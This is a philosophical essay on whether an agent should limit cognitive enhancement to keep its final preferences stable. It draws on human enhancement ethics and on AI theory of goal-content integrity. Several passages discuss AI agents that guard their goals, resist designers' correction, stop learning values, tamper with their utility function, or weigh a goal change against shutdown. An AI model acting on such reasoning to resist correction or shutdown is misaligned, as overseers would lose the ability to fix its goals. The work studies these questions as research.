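# Stable Final Preferences as a Reason to Limit Self-Modification and Cognitive Enhancement

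## The question and the terms it uses

Becoming more intelligent can change the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent that foresees this and cares about what it wants now may have a reason to stop improving itself at some point, even if every further improvement would make it more capable.

Ana is a biologist. A clinic offers her a hundred cognitive upgrades, one a month, and she may stop after any of them. Each upgrade makes her better at getting whatever she wants, because she reads faster, forgets less and plans further ahead, but it also very slightly changes what she wants for its own sake. At the start she wants two things for their own sake, the company of the friends she plays string quartets with on Thursdays and an understanding of why cells age. After the first upgrade she would care slightly less about the friends and slightly more about the cells, and she would hardly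 notice. After sixty she might skip Thursdays without regret. The clinic tells her all of this, and each later Ana would be content with how she had turned out.

### Final and instrumental preferences

Decision theorists treat a preference as a comparison, so Ana prefers one thing to another if she wants it more. She prefers the early train to the late one because the early one gets her to the quartet on time, and she would readily drop that preference if the timetable changed. This is an instrumental preference, which means she wants something because it helps to satisfy another preference. Her preference for an evening with her friends over an evening alone is at least partly a final preference, because she wants their company for its own sake. Writers on AI usually call final preferences "final goals" or "terminal values".

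Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023), an introduction to the decision theory of changing preferences, illustrates the difference with two lottery tickets. A person choosing between them is indifferent until she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and then she prefers it. Her preference between the tickets changed only because her information did, and she still prefers winning to losing, as she did before. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental, their word for final, if no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. A person who is repeatedly asked to justify her preferences eventually reaches one for which she can say only that she likes one thing more than another.

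The standard formula of decision theory separates the two kinds of change. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of each state times the utility of the outcome in that state:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome)

In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a student thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of being accepted by a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. Applying therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies. If she lowers her estimate to 30 per cent, the expected utility falls to −1 and she doesn't apply, although she wants a place as much as before. If her estimate remains 40 per cent but a place becomes worth only 10 to her, the expected utility is −2 and again she doesn't apply. An onlooker sees the same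 behaviour in both cases, but her final preferences changed only in the second. This distinction is hard to draw unless preferences are states of mind, as Strohmaier and Messerli hold, and not a shorthand for patterns of choice, as many economists have held.

Ana's case assumes that final preferences can change. A sceptic could say that only a person's information changes, and that an apparently new final preference is an old one applied to new facts. If that were true of Ana, she would have no problem, because the upgrades would only teach her how to get what she already wanted. Strohmaier and Messerli consider this possibility and argue that fundamental preferences do sometimes change.

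Preference stability is the degree to which an agent's final preferences persist over time and through changes to itself. Preference drift is a gradual change in final preferences that the agent did not aim at. Ana's case counts as drift even though she can foresee the change, because she chooses the upgrades for the abilities and the new preferences are a side effect. Drift differs from discovering what one wanted all along. Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are and would like their beliefs about them to improve. If Ana learned after her fortieth upgrade that she had only ever liked the applause, her preferences would have been stable, but her beliefs about them would have been wrong. An agent might find it hard to tell such a discovery from drift in its own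 case.

### Self-modification and enhancement

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own mind, brain or code. Ana modifies herself when she signs the consent form, even though a surgeon performs the operation. A program that rewrites its own source code modifies itself more literally. The change doesn't have to make the agent more capable. A pill that gave Ana a taste for opera would be a self-modification, even though it wouldn't make her smarter.

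Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that raises abilities such as reasoning, memory or learning. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines it in terms of how a mind handles information, from perception and attention to understanding and memory, and includes improvements to external information systems as well as internal ones. Most of the ethical literature uses a narrower definition. The standard one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), covers biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether a procedure counts as an enhancement under this definition depends on its use. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is therapy for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

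Philosophers have argued a good deal over that border, but it makes little difference to Ana's case. If an operation to repair a damaged memory made her stop caring about her friends, she would have as much reason to hesitate as if her memory had been healthy. It matters more to her case that, according to the encyclopedia, biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs because they work on particular capacities and not on whole persons. A longer life, for example, may come with a longer period of frailty. Ana has to weigh greater ability against her attachment to the things she wanted the ability for.

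The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues for a limit near the human range, sorts enhancements by how far they go. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes the definitions from Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Moderate enhancement improves significant abilities "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement improves them "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Genetic modification that brought someone up to the level of today's elite athletes would be moderate. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar had illustrated radical enhancement with people dramatically smarter than Albert Einstein, faster than Usain Bolt, or longer-lived than Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. The same classification applies whether the enhancement comes from genes, drugs or implants.

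Agar accepts that some cases fall in between. Blackford's example is a drug that lets someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds. People could argue either way about that drug, but not about implants that let a person run like a cheetah. A more awkward problem is that what counts as "currently possible" changes over time. The review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that computers have already raised human intellectual capabilities enormously by the standards of the late eighteenth century, and raises the question of whether someone at that time could have justifiably condemned them as radical. The objection is stronger if external systems count as enhancements, as they do for Bostrom and Roache, than if only changes to bodies and brains do.

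Perhaps Ana's first twenty upgrades are moderate and leave her with the memory and reasoning of a very gifted person, while the last fifty are clearly radical. Agar's two terms describe only her abilities. Agar and Blackford both accept the further claim that radical enhancement would also alter what people value. Agar calls this transformative change, which *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) defines as a change that significantly alters the value a person places on his or her experiences or achievements.

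### The argument for stopping

The case for a limit runs in four steps.

1. An agent has a reason to keep its final preferences.
2. Cognitive enhancement beyond some degree would change those preferences.
3. So the agent has a reason not to enhance itself beyond that degree.
4. Unless the gains from going further outweigh that reason, the agent should stop there.

The cutoff is the degree of modification that the agent decides not to exceed. For Ana, it is a number between 0 and 100.

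The reason to keep one's preferences cannot extend to every want. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a diner who, while ordering a huge meal, wants dessert at the end, but only if he still wants it then. By the end he is full and no longer wants dessert, so he loses nothing by going without. If Ana's love of Thursdays is likewise a wish to play quartets only as long as she enjoys them, she has no reason to protect it. Her concern for her friends is probably different, since her wish to have them in her life does not depend on her continuing to want it.

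The claim that enhancement would change final preferences is compatible with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, and a superintelligent lover of string quartets may well be possible even if the clinic's method cannot produce one. The claim about enhancement depends on the method used, so it may be true of one technique and false of another. Bostrom warns that when engineers make a machine mind by copying a human one, its values could easily become corrupted in the copying or during later enhancement.

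Ana's case also doesn't fit the second step neatly. "Beyond some degree" suggests that preferences hold steady up to a point and then change, but hers change from the first upgrade. Suppose her concern starts evenly divided between her friends and the cells, and each upgrade shifts half a percentage point from the friends to the cells. After one upgrade the division is 49.5 to 50.5, and after sixty it is 20 to 80. She must either refuse the first upgrade or decide how much change is too much, and the four steps include no method for deciding that.

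Even with a cutoff, Ana would so far have only a reason to stop, which is decisive when it outweighs all the reasons to continue. Suppose that the forty-first upgrade would let her work out a treatment for the disease that is killing the quartet's cellist. She would then have to weigh her interest in keeping her preferences against the cellist's life. Given her present concern for her friends, she should probably go ahead. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, similarly argues against Agar that a person might value her relationships deeply and still judge that the benefits of radical enhancement outweigh losing them. Davies concludes that Agar has given many people cause to hesitate, which is much weaker than the general prohibition that Agar seems to want.

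The argument supports limiting changes to final preferences, and it supports limiting ability only where greater ability brings such changes. If the clinic could sharpen Ana's memory without changing what she wants, the four steps would give no reason against it, however far beyond Einstein it took her. Legs like a cheetah's would be radical by Agar's definition but might leave her final preferences much as they were. Final preferences can also change without enhancement. Davies imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She may have a reason to resist the change, or at least to make it harder for her later self to satisfy those capitalist interests. Anyone who sets the limit at the edge of the human range is therefore assuming that values start to change seriously at about the point where human ability ends.

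Three questions remain. Does Ana have a reason to keep her present final preferences, given that each later Ana will be satisfied with the preferences she has then? If so, can her cutoff be arbitrary, so that she may sensibly stop at forty even though she has no more reason to stop there than at thirty-nine? And does prudence determine the cutoff?

Prudence here means practical reasoning about what is good for oneself over time, as distinct from morality. Ana may owe something to the patients whom a cleverer biologist could help, but that obligation is moral and enters her prudential reasoning only so far as she cares about them. In Bricker's account, the standard is the person's own concept of the good, not an onlooker's. A man who set out to get rich and succeeded may have lived prudently even if his neighbours think he wasted his life. This standard is harder to apply to Ana because her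 concept of the good will change slightly with every upgrade, so in choosing how many to take she also chooses which concept she will end up with.

The question has developed in two literatures, one on self-modifying AI and one on human enhancement. The main writers on self-modifying AI are Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), who set out an agent's instrumental reasons to preserve its goals; Joshua Gans, whose economic model of an AI that restrains its own improvement dates from 2017 or earlier; and Salib, who wrote *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). On human enhancement, Jonathan Glover's *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) was a forerunner. Agar's books of 2010 and 2014 argue for a limit, and Davies (2017) and Blackford (2021) are among those who have replied.

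## The instrumental reason to keep one's final preferences

Ana has a practical reason to keep caring about her friends. She wants to be playing quartets with them in ten years, and she is more likely to be doing so if she still wants to then. If she stopped caring about them, she would probably spend that time on something else. Her reason is instrumental because it rests on her belief that she will see more of them if her affection lasts, whether or not she thinks the affection is valuable in itself.

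The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the same point about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that almost all systems able to improve themselves would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, so protecting it also protects the agent's final preferences.

In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compared two changes that a program might make to itself. Making its algorithms more efficient would improve its performance from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to do so. Subtly altering its goal could make it behave badly, by the standard of its present goal, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist talked it into adopting the goal of burning them, it would work against its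 original goal. A sensible agent would therefore study its own workings before altering them. It would also state its goals explicitly, since its later versions will want to modify themselves too.

Omohundro expected such an agent to keep improving itself, and thought that attempts to prevent this were probably hopeless. A system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code could build a proxy agent to run the changed code. So in its original form, the argument is a reason to be careful with one's goals while one's abilities keep growing.

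### Goal-content integrity and its exceptions

Bostrom calls this instrumental goal "goal-content integrity". If an agent keeps its present final goals, its future actions are more likely to achieve them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This reason does not extend to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely revise as it learns more. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in one respect more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not care which copy carries on, provided that some copy pursues the goal. Survival tends to seem more basic to people because it is usually one of their final goals.

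Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal.

- **Social signalling.** If others can inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt the keeping of its commitments as a final goal, so that they will trust it with a deal.
- **Social preferences.** Other people may care what the agent wants. If Ana's obsession with her laboratory hurt the quartet's violist, Ana could have a reason, for the violist's sake, to care less about cells.
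- **Preferences about one's own goals.** Someone may have the final goal of becoming a person whom compassion moves.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

Omohundro had already allowed for exceptions involving the resources needed to store a utility function, unusual utility functions that refer to themselves, and threats. For example, an agent that gives itself a preference for revenge, even when revenge would harm its other goals, may deter its enemies by telling them and so never have to act on it. In all these cases the agent changes a goal because its existing goals favour the change, which is the same reasoning that usually leads it to keep its goals.

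People who decide to have a child are harder to classify. They may not much like children, yet expect that they will come to value their own child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become the kind of person who cares about someone in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the new goal with them. In either case, an existing preference supports the change. Perhaps some parents have neither preference and accept that they will want different things. They are not judging the future by their present final preferences, so the instrumental argument gives them no reason to hesitate.

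Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement as a separate instrumental goal. Better reasoning makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, so agents of many kinds have a reason to seek it, but some agents may lack that reason even if enhancement would leave all their preferences intact. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence. A bookmaker can combine bets into a guaranteed loss for someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but a person who never bets loses little by keeping those beliefs. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thinks the reason for enhancement is strongest for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it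 liked. Ana is somewhere in between, since a great deal of extra intelligence would be useful in her research but probably not in what she does on Thursdays.

Keeping one's goals may have firmer instrumental support than cognitive enhancement does. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, and works out which choices to expect of it. Gallow finds some bias towards preserving its desires but none towards cognitive enhancement. Such agents also lean towards acts that leave less to chance, and enhancement seems to leave more to chance because the agent won't know what it will choose once its mind has changed. Gallow also points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A machine whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay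 the milk if it made itself cleverer first. These biases are slight, and Ana's desires are not a random draw, but the result suggests that the argument for preserving goals doesn't depend on having human ones.

### A formal model

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for one kind of agent and fails for two others.

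They start from a standard model in which an agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so that the value of a future is

score at step 1 + γ × score at step 2 + γ² × score at step 3 + …

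This sum can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is what a perfect score at every step would add up to.

Everitt and colleagues add the possibility of self-modification to this model. With each action, the agent now both does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. If it chooses its current utility function, it leaves itself unchanged. The model deliberately exaggerates the power to self-modify by letting the agent adopt any available utility function at any time, because if an agent with that much power doesn't misuse it, an agent with less power won't either. A version in which the agent instead rewrites its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) gives much the same results.

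The three kinds of agent differ in how they evaluate a future in which they have changed.

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores every step by its present utility function, but predicts the future as though its present self would go on making the decisions, whatever modification it makes now.
- A **realistic** agent also scores every step by its present utility function, but predicts that its modified self will make the later decisions.

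Their running example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface allows it to type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the program earns 0.6 a step by playing chess. Counting from the step after the choice, keeping its goal is worth

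0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

If it types the command, it will score 1 per step by the new goal, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that it then stops playing, since the new goal gives it no reason to play. Switching is then worth 0 by the old goal.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
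| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches because it judges the two futures by different goals, and the new goal is easier to satisfy. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it mistakenly expects to keep playing chess after the switch. If it happens to type the command, it will score 0 by its old goal, not the 6 it predicted. Only the realistic agent both applies the old goal and foresees that a program without that goal won't play chess.

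Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A hedonistic agent acts optimally by always adopting the utility function that returns 1, since 1 is the highest utility it can get at each step. An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in a modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function.

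The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is still acting optimally and considers a successor policy that would do worse, by the original utility function, after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, this successor has a strictly lower expected value than one that would act optimally after every percept. The agent therefore rejects it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, but that is also true of ignorant agents. The later theorem is stronger because it covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent. It still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the program but leaves its behaviour essentially the same.

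Several assumptions limit what this proves about Ana. The agents know exactly what each modification will do to them. They also choose optimally from the start, so they have nothing to gain by becoming cleverer, and the model doesn't cover agents that optimise imperfectly. Neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its percepts depend on the modification itself. The chess program loses no points for having changed its goal, and the world responds only to its moves. This last assumption lets the model test the instrumental argument on its own, because a realistic agent turns down the new goal without any dislike of change as such.

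Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well, since they measure how well an agent does by its original utility function. So the theorem cannot show that an agent ought to be realistic. If Ana were a hedonist, the clinic's assurance that each later Ana will be content should be enough for her. But the same assurance would also be enough for her to take a pill that left her wanting only to count ceiling tiles, as long as she always had more to count. Most people would refuse that pill, which suggests that they judge the future at least partly by what they want now.

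Realistic agents will also resist correction if their designers gave them the wrong utility function. If such an agent learns what to value by updating its utility function, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Ana would have a similar problem if she counted every discovery about what she wants as a change in what she wants, because the instrumental argument would then give her a reason to stop making such discoveries.

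### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails by that standard, because by the time it stops pursuing the goal, it no longer has it. They imagine Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She doesn't fail on either day to achieve a goal she has at the time.

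The paper denies only that giving up a goal is irrational. In a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually instrumentally rational.

One critic in that discussion replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is passing up a necessary means to that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler hold that this doesn't violate means-rationality, since the failure comes only after she has lost the goal. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them while she still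 has the goal.

The critic seems to be right about Marian, who wants the wall blue whether or not she still cares tomorrow. Ronya's case is less clear, because a natural reading of her goal is that she wants to eat cake as long as she likes eating it. She would then be like Bricker's diner, who wanted dessert only if he would still want it at the end of the meal, and she would lose nothing by changing. Ana's wish to keep her friends in her life is closer to Marian's, so the argument applies to it.

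### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

A realistic agent wants only to achieve its goal, so it would give the goal up if that were the best way to achieve it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across many fields, could often be in that position. They accept the usual case for keeping a goal. If a machine that makes paperclips considers switching to thumbtacks, it still cares only about paperclips, so it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will probably keep the goal it has.

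An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by adopting a different one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain with a neuroscanner and a gun, who can see the agent's utility function and will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts another. A machine that values paperclips couldn't satisfy the villain by keeping that goal and merely behaving as if it valued thumbtacks, because the villain responds to the goal itself, not to the machine's behavior.

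The chess program can face the same threat. Suppose someone will shut it down for good unless it adopts a goal that leaves it playing less chess, so that it scores only 0.3 per step by its old goal. Refusing is worth 0, and switching is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, so a realistic agent would switch. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because they assume that the modification itself doesn't affect what the program observes next, and here it does.

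Many of the cases that Miller and colleagues describe are less violent. In one, an AGI promises a woman called Alice a reward if she plays nicely in a game. Alice can see that it will have nothing to gain by paying her afterwards, so she doesn't play nicely. If the AGI visibly changed its utility function so that it hated breaking its word, she would trust it, and it would do better even by its old utility function. In another case, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies openly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips of any colour.

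According to Miller and colleagues, an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. They think this is usually the case only when the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly see its goals. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would therefore probably leave its goals alone. If a machine tampers with its own internal score, they think its real goal was always a high score and its designers had misunderstood that goal, so they don't count it as an exception.

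A change that serves an agent's current goal can lead to a later change that doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both objects equally. A third machine, which values thumbtacks and aims to eliminate paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new shared goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser now aims to eliminate paperclips, even though each change served the goals it had at the time. It could have guarded against this by including in the first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

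Ana's position resembles a simpler case of Gallow's, which involves no onlookers. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it gives her the sole goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right one restores her original goal. If she protects her goal by never touching the left button, she achieves nothing. If she presses it, she will lose her goal, press the right button, get her goal back and press the left one again. She cannot take the useful action without changing her goal, whereas in the model of Everitt and colleagues an agent always can. The upgrades at Ana's clinic also come with a change in her preferences. Each might do enough for her friends and her research, by her present standards, to make up for her caring slightly less about her friends afterwards.

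The instrumental argument therefore gives Ana a defeasible reason to keep her final preferences. Other considerations can defeat it, including those same preferences if a changed self would serve them better. The argument gives her no reason to refuse greater ability that leaves her preferences intact. If the chess program could raise its score from 0.6 to 0.8 per step with its goal unchanged, its future would be worth 8 instead of 6, and a realistic agent would accept the change.

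The reason also disappears if the preference would be satisfied anyway. Suppose all Ana wanted from biology was for somebody to find out why cells age, and a colleague was certain to do it. She could then lose interest in cells without making that discovery any less likely. If she still minded losing the interest, she would value its stability for its own sake.

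## Valuing stability for its own sake

Like Ana, her colleague Ravi wants somebody to find out why cells age and doesn't mind who does it. Suppose another institute is certain to publish the answer next spring. The clinic offers them both a pill that cures hay fever but also replaces their interest in cells with an equally absorbing interest in beetles. Ravi takes it because the answer will be published whatever he wants by then. Ana refuses because she would rather have hay fever than become someone who no longer cares about cells.

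Ravi values the stability of his preferences only instrumentally, for the sake of goal-content integrity. If the discovery depended on his work, he would refuse the pill as firmly as Ana does, and an onlooker could not tell them apart. Ana shares his instrumental reason, but she also values stability for its own sake.

Her attitude amounts to an extra cost. Let d be the share of an agent's concern that has moved from one thing to another, so that d is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if everything has. Let k be how much the agent minds such movement. Then

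value of a future = value of what happens in it − k × d

where the agent judges what happens by its present preferences. Suppose the discovery is worth 10 to each of them and a summer without hay fever is worth 1. Half their concern is for cells, so the pill moves half of it and d is 0.5. Ravi's k is 0, so the pill gives him 11 instead of 10. If Ana's k is 4, the pill gives her 11 − 4 × 0.5 = 9, and she does better without it.

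### What such an agent gives up

Ana forgoes a cure that had no other drawback for her. With a large enough k, an agent would give up far more. The chess program that had to choose between a new goal and permanent shutdown stood to gain 3 by switching and nothing by refusing. Whether a k above 3 would make it refuse depends on what k penalizes. If k applies only to having different preferences, the program should refuse, because shutdown would leave it with no preferences and so no penalty. If k applies to losing its present preferences, the program should switch, because shutdown would end them more thoroughly than a new goal would. People who value their attachments mostly seem to want them to continue, so they needn't prefer death to a change in their preferences.

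The formula also penalizes changes that improve a person's preferences. Suppose Ana wants, for its own sake, to see the laboratory down the corridor fail. The wish is left over from an old quarrel, and she would be glad to lose it if she thought about it calmly. An upgrade that removed the wish would still increase d, so she would have to count that improvement as a loss.

She can avoid this by giving each preference its own weight:

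cost = w₁ × change in preference 1 + w₂ × change in preference 2 + …

She can give a high weight to a preference she very much wants to keep and zero to one she wouldn't miss. She can give the grudge a negative weight, so that losing it counts as a gain. But with these weights, she objects to losing only some preferences rather than to change as such, and she needs grounds for distinguishing those preferences from the rest.

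### Cohen's conservatism

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered one such ground in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. She can also value it because of its special relation to her.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first kind of value with Michelangelo's *David*. They imagine that he carved it from a unique material and could destroy it to make an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should keep the *David*. A bride who keeps her wedding dress illustrates the second kind, since a finer dress wouldn't be the one she married in. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify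 a replacement, though people would still have something to regret.

The argument about statues and dresses applies to Ana's preferences only if her caring about something is valuable in itself, apart from what it leads her to do. This is plausible for her affection for her friends and perhaps for her curiosity, but not for her grudge. Even a valuable preference may not give her a reason to keep it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that a pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet nobody has a reason to keep one when a slightly better one is available. Many of Ana's tastes may be like that. If she came to enjoy Haydn a little more and Brahms a little less, it is hard to see what she should regret.

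Cohen considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because they help make human beings the creatures we cherish. That reason does not require keeping every bad feature. Pugh and colleagues imagine Charles, who takes a drug to reduce his pathological envy because it is wrecking his marriage and therapy has failed. A conservative could hardly object, since Charles gives up an existing feature of himself to keep an existing marriage that matters more to him.

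Cohen did not object to every change in a thing worth keeping. He wanted All Souls College, Oxford, to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has put in plumbing and electricity without losing its character, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would damage it. They call the acceptable changes organic, meaning that they preserve continuity with the thing's history, form and function. A slow change isn't necessarily organic, because the tower would damage the college even if it were built very gradually. So the clinic cannot reassure Ana merely by spreading a large change over a hundred months. A cost modelled on All Souls would also stay near zero while Ana remained recognisably the same sort of person and then climb steeply, instead of rising evenly with d as it does in the formula. Pugh and colleagues admit, though, that it is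 hard to draw the line between organic changes and others.

Later philosophers have tried to explain why existing things should have this privilege, and their explanations differ in what they give us reason to preserve. Samuel Scheffler, in Nebel's account, holds that valuing something involves an attachment that gives a person reason to preserve it. Ana therefore has a reason to preserve her friendships, but she has a reason to preserve her *caring* about them only if she values that too, as some people do. Nebel prefers to say that we should preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and survival is good for it. A friendship can fare well or badly, and ending it is bad for it. It is much less clear how an interest in cells could fare well or badly, so Nebel's view probably gives Ana reason to preserve her preferences only as a way of preserving other things.

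Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the bias to human psychology. People grow attached to what they have, breaking an attachment hurts, and someone who always looks for something better may live less happily than someone who accepts what is there. Ana would feel little of that pain, since her attachments would fade too gradually for her to notice. She might still be less content, because a person who decides every month whether to alter herself again could find it hard to enjoy any version of herself. But that is a reason to stop upgrading at some point, and she could stop after sixty upgrades as well as before the first.

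### Self-conception and loyalty

Cohen also connected his bias with identity in a loose social sense, which Davies takes to involve a person's self-conception. If Ana thinks of her friendships as part of herself, she will find the rewards of enhancement less attractive, because the person enjoying them won't "really" be Ana.

This supports keeping a few central preferences. Ana may think of herself as a quartet player and a biologist, but probably not as someone who prefers the early train. It doesn't support keeping preferences she would rather not have, and Davies notes that a person who dislikes who she is might welcome a radical change of attitude. Robert Adams, whose work Pugh and colleagues discuss, sets a similar condition. He argues that if people's actual lives are good, they have reason to prefer them to better lives with thoroughly different projects and friendships.

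Loyalty is harder to classify. Suppose the clinic could train an actor to replace Ana on Thursdays so convincingly that the other three players never noticed. Their evenings would be as good as before, and her indifference would do them no harm. She would probably still object to losing her affection for them, but she needn't value stability in general to do so. Caring about her friends is part of being their friend, so if she stops caring, the friendship is over, whoever plays the viola. The beetle pill, by contrast, could leave what Ana wanted untouched, because the discovery did not depend on her wanting it.

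So loyalty gives Ana a strong reason to keep one preference, because keeping it is part of what she wants. The reason doesn't cover her interest in cells, which she could lose without letting anyone down once the institute has the answer. It also allows changes that would make her a better friend. Pugh and colleagues contrast a man who leaves his wife for someone more charming with a wife who hopes her husband will get over his envy. The man is disloyal, but the wife's hope may express her love. If an upgrade made Ana more patient with the cellist's tuning, her friends could reasonably regard it as a kindness.

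### Openness to new values

Blackford accepts that the case against radical enhancement would be straightforward if our current values included a wish that they not change. But that wish is not a plausible universal human value, and Blackford doubts that even most readers of the debate share it. People have children, join the army and train as doctors, knowing that their priorities will change. Children generally want to grow up, although they may sense that adults care about different things. Blackford concludes that people's values already include some openness to changes in those values.

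These choices show that few people have a very large k, but not that most people's k is zero. A woman who minds changing may still have a child because she expects the child to be worth it, just as Ana, with a k of 4, would take the beetle pill if it cured something worse than hay fever. Blackford's objection counts against the claim that everybody should stop at some point because everybody values stability. But if Ana values stability, she has a reason to stop even if Ravi has none, because her reason doesn't depend on what other people value.

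The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who actively seek new values. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) starts from a dilemma. If a person's new values continue her old ones, she hasn't really changed herself, but if they don't, it is hard to see how the change could be her own work. Her *Proleptic Reasons* examines someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. This person can't yet hear much of what is good in it, but she knows her appreciation falls short and wants to improve it. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that she acts for the sake of a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. In Callard's view, acting on such a reason is not a way of satisfying values one already has.

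A sceptic could reply that the listener already wants to become a person who loves music, and that this ordinary wish explains everything she does. On either account, a simple penalty for distance would wrongly count her growing love of Schubert as a loss. Anyone who aspires to anything needs a negative weight on some changes, so that they count as gains. Ana, however, doesn't aspire to care less about her friends. She wants the abilities, and caring less comes with them. If she hoped to become like some great scientist she admired who lived only for the laboratory, the same upgrades would help her.

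Even someone who wants to change may not know what she will change into. Blackford borrows Callard's contrast between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires, because she has seen doctors at work and has some idea of how they think, while a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure. Radical enhancement is an adventure for now, since nobody has been through it and can describe it to others. Blackford treats that as a reason to hesitate, and it applies even to people who don't value stability.

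Ana's present values may also be mistaken. Blackford observes that earlier generations, had they foreseen how values would change, might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos. The people who now approve are products of those changes, so their approval doesn't prove that the changes were improvements. Still, most people can think of something they once wanted for its own sake and are glad to have outgrown. An agent that strongly prefers to avoid any change in its values will tend to keep the mistaken ones too.

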